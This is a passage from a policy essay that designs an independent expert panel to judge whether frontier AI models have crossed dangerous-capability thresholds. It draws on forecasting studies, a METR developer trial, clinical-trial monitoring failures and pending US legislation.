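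That criticism seems a little harsh, because the companies also promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. But an auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own procedures. Anthropic followed its procedure for Opus 4.6, and the survey still could not distinguish a 1% chance that the model had crossed the line from a 49% chance. The accord also gives nobody the power to issue a warning over a company's objections, a power the EU's scientific panel has by law.

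### How well experts have predicted AI

All these arrangements rely on experts who can recognise a dangerous ability when it arrives. Few of their verdicts can be checked, but their forecasts can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute compared their predictions about AI with what had happened:

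| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on exam questions from many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters, who had the best general records, did worse than the experts. A panel that weighted its members by their scores on questions about elections or wars might therefore give the most weight to those who underestimate AI. However, this evidence comes from only four outcomes, which are closely related because a model that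 is better at reasoning will improve on all of them.

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is closer to what a safety panel would do. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect a model to do this before 2030. Tests run with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

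These experts chose a warning sign, said it would multiply the risk by five, and then failed to see how close it was. A panel of the same people might well have voted "not crossed" in early 2025 if it had relied on their general sense of AI progress instead of testing the newest model. It is still unclear whether their estimate of the risk itself is right, because distinguishing a 0.3% risk from a 1.5% risk would take too many years of observation to be useful. A high score on laboratory problems also doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

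In spring 2026 the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. The earlier results suggest that the dates may be too late, but outperforming top professionals in all these occupations is much harder than reaching a test score, so the earlier pattern may not hold.

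Experts have also overestimated AI. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

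The slowdown did not recur in early results from a larger experiment with 57 developers, which METR published in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Many developers had refused to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most. METR thought the true benefit was likely larger.

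METR distrusted the Opus 4.6 survey because of this trial. If developers can't tell whether AI has just made them faster or slower, Anthropic's staff may not know how close a model is to replacing a colleague. But the developers in the trial overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same in February 2026, the model was even further from the threshold than they believed, and "not crossed" was a safer verdict than METR's criticism implies.

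The forecasting studies found the opposite error, probably because they measured something different. Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests, while the people in METR's trial overestimated how much it helped with everyday work. For the Opus 4.6 question, staff had to judge what the model could do now and guess what three months of better tools would add. They might have overestimated its current abilities and underestimated the improvement. Anthropic could have learned which mistake they had made by recording each person's probability and checking it three months later, but the lowest answer on the form was "less than 50%", so there was almost nothing to score.

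## A panel design drawn from the evidence

Anthropic could have asked its 16 staff for probabilities at almost no cost. Several other ways to protect expert judgment are just as cheap. The expensive ones concern who sits on a panel and what a developer may do while it deliberates. Suppose a national law creates a standing panel of nine experts to review the most capable AI models from every developer. Ten rules would cover the failures that have damaged other expert bodies:

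| Rule | Failure it targets | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Several appointers, single staggered terms, automatic replacements | Political appointment | Good on the harm from vacancies, weak on the rest |
| No shares in developers, and no recent work for only one of them | Regulatory capture | Mixed (FDA votes) |
| Direct access to the model and raw results | Regulatory capture | Moderate (nuclear inquiries, METR's exercises) |
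| Guidelines on the evidence, written in advance | Bending the standard | Moderate (clinical trials, with known failures) |
| Private written estimates before discussion | Groupthink and herding | Fairly strong (experiments) |
| Simultaneous votes | Herding | Fairly strong (the FDA's 2007 reform) |
| Published estimates and dissents | Pressure toward consensus | Suggestive (IPCC, Opus 4.6 survey) |
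| Calibration questions | Overconfidence | Moderate (tests of Cooke's method) |
| A deadline, with a hold if the panel misses it | Delay | Moderate (nuclear cases) |
| A finding separate from the decision on what to do | Political pressure on the finding | Weak (mainly the mpox vote) |

Nobody has tried these rules on a panel that judges AI models, so even the strongest evidence comes from other fields.

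### Filling the seats

The head of government, the legislature and the national academies of science would each choose three members. Members would serve a single six-year term, so none of them would need to please anyone to win a second. Each appointer would fill one seat every two years. (The US Constitution doesn't let Congress appoint officials who exercise executive power, so an American version might have Congress and the academies propose shortlists.)

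A president would then fill two seats in a four-year term. If both appointees always vote "not crossed" and the other seven members are each right 70% of the time, at least four members still vote "crossed" for 87% of models that have crossed the line, and at least five do for 65%. The panel is more vulnerable to appointees who always vote "crossed". With two of them, at least four members vote "crossed" for 67% of harmless models.

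If an appointer leaves a seat empty for 60 days, the next person on a published list of already-cleared alternates takes it. The vaccine committee and the weapons safety board show how much harm vacancies can do, but no evidence shows that several appointers choose better experts than one. The main drawback is that a bad panel becomes harder to reform. Lawmakers could still abolish it, as Japanese lawmakers did with their country's nuclear regulators.

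A president could try to defeat the rule by dismissing members, which *Trump v. Slaughter* probably allows if the panel can stop a company's work. The list of alternates makes this less useful, because the next person on it may be no more lenient, and the president might have to dismiss several people in public to get a lenient panel.

### Money, jobs and access

A ban on every tie to industry would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* describes how four drug companies struggled to find independent monitors for a safety study, because all four had long worked with many of the leading specialists. The FDA's records suggest that ties to a single company are the most worrying. The charter would therefore exclude anyone who owns shares in any developer or has recently done paid work for only one, and would require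 members to disclose all other ties. Work for several developers may be less reassuring than it is in medicine, however, because AI developers, unlike the makers of rival drugs, may share an interest in lenient decisions.

Panel members' future jobs matter as well as their past ones. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to work there. He mentions entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000. Paying nine panel members that much would cost $3.6 million a year, which a levy on all developers could easily cover without any company paying its own reviewer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would put off some good candidates, and they can't stop a company from informally promising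 someone a job for when the period ends.

Panel members would use the model themselves, run their own tests and read raw results. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July and published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would give company auditors similar access. They could see unredacted material and question staff, but a developer could forbid copying and make them read documents on its premises. Those limits are worth accepting to keep a dangerous model's details from leaking.

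A developer could defeat the rule by handing over material slowly or selectively. The panel's time limit would therefore start only when the panel confirms it has full access, and the developer could not release the model before then. Slow delivery would delay the developer's own release. Selective delivery is harder to prevent. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

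### Guidelines borrowed from clinical trials

The best argument for bright-line triggers is that nine well-informed people can still talk themselves into a convenient answer. Clinical trials have long handled a similar problem by combining a preset number with judgment. A data monitoring committee sees a trial's results while the trial is running, usually when the researchers can't, and recommends whether to continue. It works from stopping guidelines that the researchers wrote before they had any results.

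*The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* is the protocol for a trial in people who had survived a brain haemorrhage. The trial's committee may need to see a difference of at least three standard errors before it recommends stopping the trial. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one look in 370. The committee must also judge whether the evidence would change how doctors treat patients, which no formula can settle. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, argues that committees should depart from such guidelines only when unexpected findings upset the overall balance of benefits and risks.

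An AI panel could do the same. Before seeing any results, it would publish which ones would lead it to presume that a model had crossed the line and which would lead it to presume the opposite. A member could vote against the presumption only by explaining in writing what unexpected finding justified it. The panel would lose some flexibility, since the guidelines will sometimes fit a new kind of model badly.

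The Dutch trial PROPATRIA shows how this can go wrong. Patients with severe inflammation of the pancreas received either probiotics, which are supposedly helpful bacteria, or a placebo. *The Effects of Probiotic Supplementation on Experimental Acute Pancreatitis* reports that 16% of the patients on probiotics died, compared with 6% of those on the placebo.

The trial had a rule that should have stopped it early. After 184 patients, the monitoring committee calculated how likely a result at least as favourable to probiotics would be if they had no effect on infections. A probability above 0.382 meant that the trial was unlikely to succeed and should end. According to *Statistics, ethics, and probiotica* (Gill, 2008), the correct figure was 0.87, because infections were more common among the patients on probiotics. But the committee didn't know which group was taking probiotics, so it did the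 calculation both ways. Each time, the software reported 0.21, the probability for whichever direction the data favoured. The committee recommended continuing, and the trial went on to include 296 patients.

A bright-line trigger would have failed in the same way, because the mistake was in reading the number. The committee had also noticed more deaths in one group, but put this down to those patients having been sicker at the start. Gill recommends that a professional statistician who knows which group is which should advise every such committee. The trial's protocol, *Probiotic prophylaxis in patients with predicted severe acute pancreatitis (PROPATRIA)* (Besselink, Timmerman, Buskens and colleagues, 2004), lists five monitors, four of whom worked at the same Utrecht hospital as the trial's leaders. An outsider might have asked more questions, though nothing suggests that the four were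 protecting their colleagues.

The error also stayed hidden because the researchers refused to share the interim data with other scientists. Gill worked out what had happened from figures the researchers accidentally gave journalists. He thinks a better design might have saved a few lives at best.

Other committees have weaker rules than PROPATRIA's. *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial* (Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues, 2016) reports that protocols often leave stopping guidelines vague or omit them. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters. Four did not specify how the committee should reach a decision, and only two covered disputes with the people running the trial. One of those two allowed the committee to disband but barred members from saying publicly what they had recommended.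 The sample is small partly because charters are hard to get; the researchers asked 18 COVID-19 trials for theirs and received four.

The case for outside monitors is still strong, because the people running a trial strongly want it to continue. *What are the roles and valued attributes of a Trial Steering Committee?*, a study of eight troubled trials, quotes one lead investigator: "I would have done anything to not have the trial stopped." The investigator later accepted that stopping it had been correct.

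### From sealed estimates to a published vote

As in the IDEA protocol, members would write down their probabilities, seal them, and later revise them in private. Unlike in IDEA, they would discuss only the evidence before seeing each other's numbers. After revising their estimates, they would all vote at the same time. The procedure adds perhaps two days to a review. Members could defeat it by comparing notes beforehand. A briefing that recommends a verdict could also influence all nine members at once, so the panel's staff would give no recommendation until members had sealed their estimates.

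A member votes "crossed" if she thinks it more likely than not that the line has been crossed. Because such a vote can hide serious doubts, as the Opus 4.6 survey could have done, the panel would publish the vote, every member's estimate and the reasons on each side. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, recommends similar disclosures. A report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what would prove its conclusions wrong, how long reviewers had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed. But the standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still run a poor test.

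Some evidence will have to stay secret, and secrecy can protect bad reasoning, as it did in PROPATRIA. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their own reports if they justified each redaction and gave the government a full copy. Having an official who works for neither the developer nor the panel make the redactions would be safer. The panel would say whether its conclusion depends on anything the public can't see.

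Panel members may be afraid of angering a developer or a president if their votes are public. FDA committee members still disagree when they vote openly, but AI researchers may depend more on the companies they assess. A reasonable compromise is to publish the estimates and votes immediately without names and add the names two years later. This delays accountability, and insiders may still guess who voted which way. No experiment has tested this compromise, so it rests on a judgment about competing risks.

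Members would also answer about 20 forecasting questions a year, such as how a model will score on a test next month. The questions should be about AI, since good records in general forecasting did not help the superforecasters predict AI progress. Answering them would take each member a few hours a year. Every vote would count equally at first, because a handful of answers is too few to judge a member's accuracy. A developer could undermine the scores by leaking results to a friendly member.

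### Who decides, and by when

The legislature would set the threshold, the panel would say only whether the model had crossed it, and an elected or politically appointed official would decide what to do about it. The US government currently combines some of these jobs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

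Separating the finding from the decision lets an official ignore the panel, as the FDA did with aducanumab. It also doesn't stop members from thinking about consequences, so a member who expects the official to overreact may vote "not crossed" while believing otherwise. The published estimates give some protection against this, because a 70% estimate next to a "not crossed" vote would be hard to explain.

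The panel would have ten days to vote. If it missed the deadline, the developer would have to stop, as if the panel had voted for a short hold. Some proposals do the reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a framework that requires government testing before release but lets the developer go ahead if the testers don't finish in time. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the testing agency's capacity. Anyone who wanted to weaken such a rule could cut the agency's budget.

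Stopping by default would let an official hurt a disfavoured company by understaffing the panel. The developer could therefore ask a court to order a vote.

### A short hold on four votes

If four of the nine members vote "crossed", a 14-day hold begins. During a hold, the developer may not release the model, train it further or use it outside the team that tests it. The panel must use the time to get fresh evidence and then vote again. Five votes extend the hold for up to 45 days while the official decides what to do. With fewer than five votes, the hold ends immediately, and nobody can start another without new evidence.

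Suppose a developer submits a model that might help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. In the developer's trial, people used the model to write laboratory protocols, which contained an average of 3.4 critical errors. Under its guidelines, the panel presumes that a model has crossed the danger line if the average is 1.8 or fewer, the level that would have worried Anthropic, and that it has not if the average is five or more, so this result falls between the two thresholds.

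**Day 1.** The panel confirms that it has full access, and its ten days begin. Members spend the next few days testing the model and reading the raw results.

**Day 5.** They seal their first estimates, which range from 5% to 70%, with an average of 29%. Only two are above 50%.

**Day 6.** The members discuss the evidence. A virologist has noticed that half the participants had two days to work and half had four. Those with four days averaged only 2.3 errors. The developer's summary gave just the average for all participants.

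**Day 7.** The members see each other's estimates and argue about whether four days is more realistic than two.

**Day 8.** They revise their estimates to 5%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 75%, an average of 41%, and vote four to five. The hold begins, although majority rule would have let the developer release the model now. The panel announces that another laboratory will repeat the trial with four days for everyone. Each member predicts the result, and the prediction will count toward their forecasting score.

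**Day 18.** The new trial finds an average of 2.0 errors, just above the level at which the panel would presume a crossing.

**Day 21.** The panel votes six to three that the model has crossed the threshold, and the hold continues. The four members who voted "crossed" on day 8 do so again, and two others join them.

On day 30, the responsible official allows the release on condition that the developer blocks dangerous biology questions for everyone except vetted laboratories. The official publishes the reasons. The hold ends when the developer shows that the block works.

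In this example, the public knows how divided the experts were, what evidence changed their minds and who decided to release the model, even though nobody ever learns whether the model could have helped someone build a weapon.

### Why the second vote is not independent

The same people vote both times, so the two votes are not separate checks. Those who voted "crossed" on day 8 have a reason to read 2.0 errors as proof that they were right, while the others can just as easily point out that 2.0 is still above the line.

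The table assumes, as in the voting models, that each member is right 70% of the time in the first vote and makes errors independently of the others. It shows how often both votes pass, so that the hold is extended:

| How members vote the second time | Real crossings | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of their first vote, right 70% of the time | 88% | 2.7% |
| Each is as likely to repeat the first vote as to judge afresh | 89% | 6.4% |
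| Everyone repeats the first vote | 90% | 9.9% |
| Independently of their first vote, right 80% of the time | 96% | 0.5% |

If everyone repeats their first vote, the hold produces the same result as a single majority vote. Even fully independent second votes don't catch more crossings unless the new evidence is better than the old. The value of the hold therefore depends mostly on what the panel can learn in 14 days. Using a different laboratory helps, and so would replacing three members with alternates who did not take part in the first vote, though the alternates would need time to catch up. If both trials share a flaw, neither step will reveal it.

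A minority trigger causes more false alarms. A four-vote trigger flags 27% of harmless models, compared with 10% for a five-vote trigger. If the panel reviews 20 models a year and two of them have crossed the threshold, it would start about seven short holds, of which five would be false alarms. Those five would delay developers by about 70 days in total. Between 0.5 and 1.8 harmless models a year would then face a longer hold, depending on how independent the second vote is.

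Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a two-week delay does. A developer that releases a model every two weeks would lose about one release cycle. That is a substantial loss, but missing a biological threshold could do far more harm. If short holds led to months of lost work, or if developers abroad used the time to overtake safer ones, the first vote should need five members too.

### What others have proposed

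Most published proposals focus on testing models or stopping them, and less on how people should judge whether the test results justify stopping. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that developer and all the others should pause work on similar models. They would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting certain safety thresholds. In the weakest of the proposal's four versions, only public pressure makes developers pause. The other three rely on an agreement among developers, a shared auditor that developers sign up with, and a law.

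Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing the tests, which they call one of the most important and difficult parts of the scheme. A panel could define this. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement between competitors to pause could break antitrust law, and suggest that having a third party notify the other developers might avoid some of the problem. The panel could be that third party, but it should not automatically pause every similar model, because a single false alarm would then stop several companies at once.

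Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings about AI companies and their models expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The panel's verdicts should expire in the same way. A verdict of "not crossed" would lapse if the developer substantially improved the model or its tools, or if an incident revealed an ability the panel had not considered.

The FRONTIER Act has the closest thing to a two-stage hold. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a final one, renewable only with a fresh finding. Developers could demand a hearing at which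 the secretary would have to justify the order.

The bill's fixed time limits and rights of appeal are sensible. But the developer chooses its own verifier, one official decides at both stages, and an order expires unless someone renews it, even if the danger remains. By September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no progress on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees.

Senators were also drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who should run the tests. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models, with protection against political favouritism. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models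 blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a later Anthropic draft that would set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures. Experts would find such a threshold hard to apply because they would have to predict both what a model can do and what criminals will do with it.

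In the House bill and in Amodei's proposal, the government makes the final decision. This fits the objection that governments will not accept a panel they can't control, an objection recent history mostly supports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest American state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. For this reason, the charter leaves the lasting decision with an official. The automatic hold still takes the decision out of the government's control for 14 days, and governments may refuse to accept even that.

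A weaker version would let the official cancel a hold within 48 hours by signing a public explanation. Similarly, the US energy secretary already has to respond publicly to the weapons safety board's recommendations. An official determined to release a dangerous model could still do so, but would have to take public responsibility for the decision, knowing that at least four of the nine experts thought the model had crossed the threshold.
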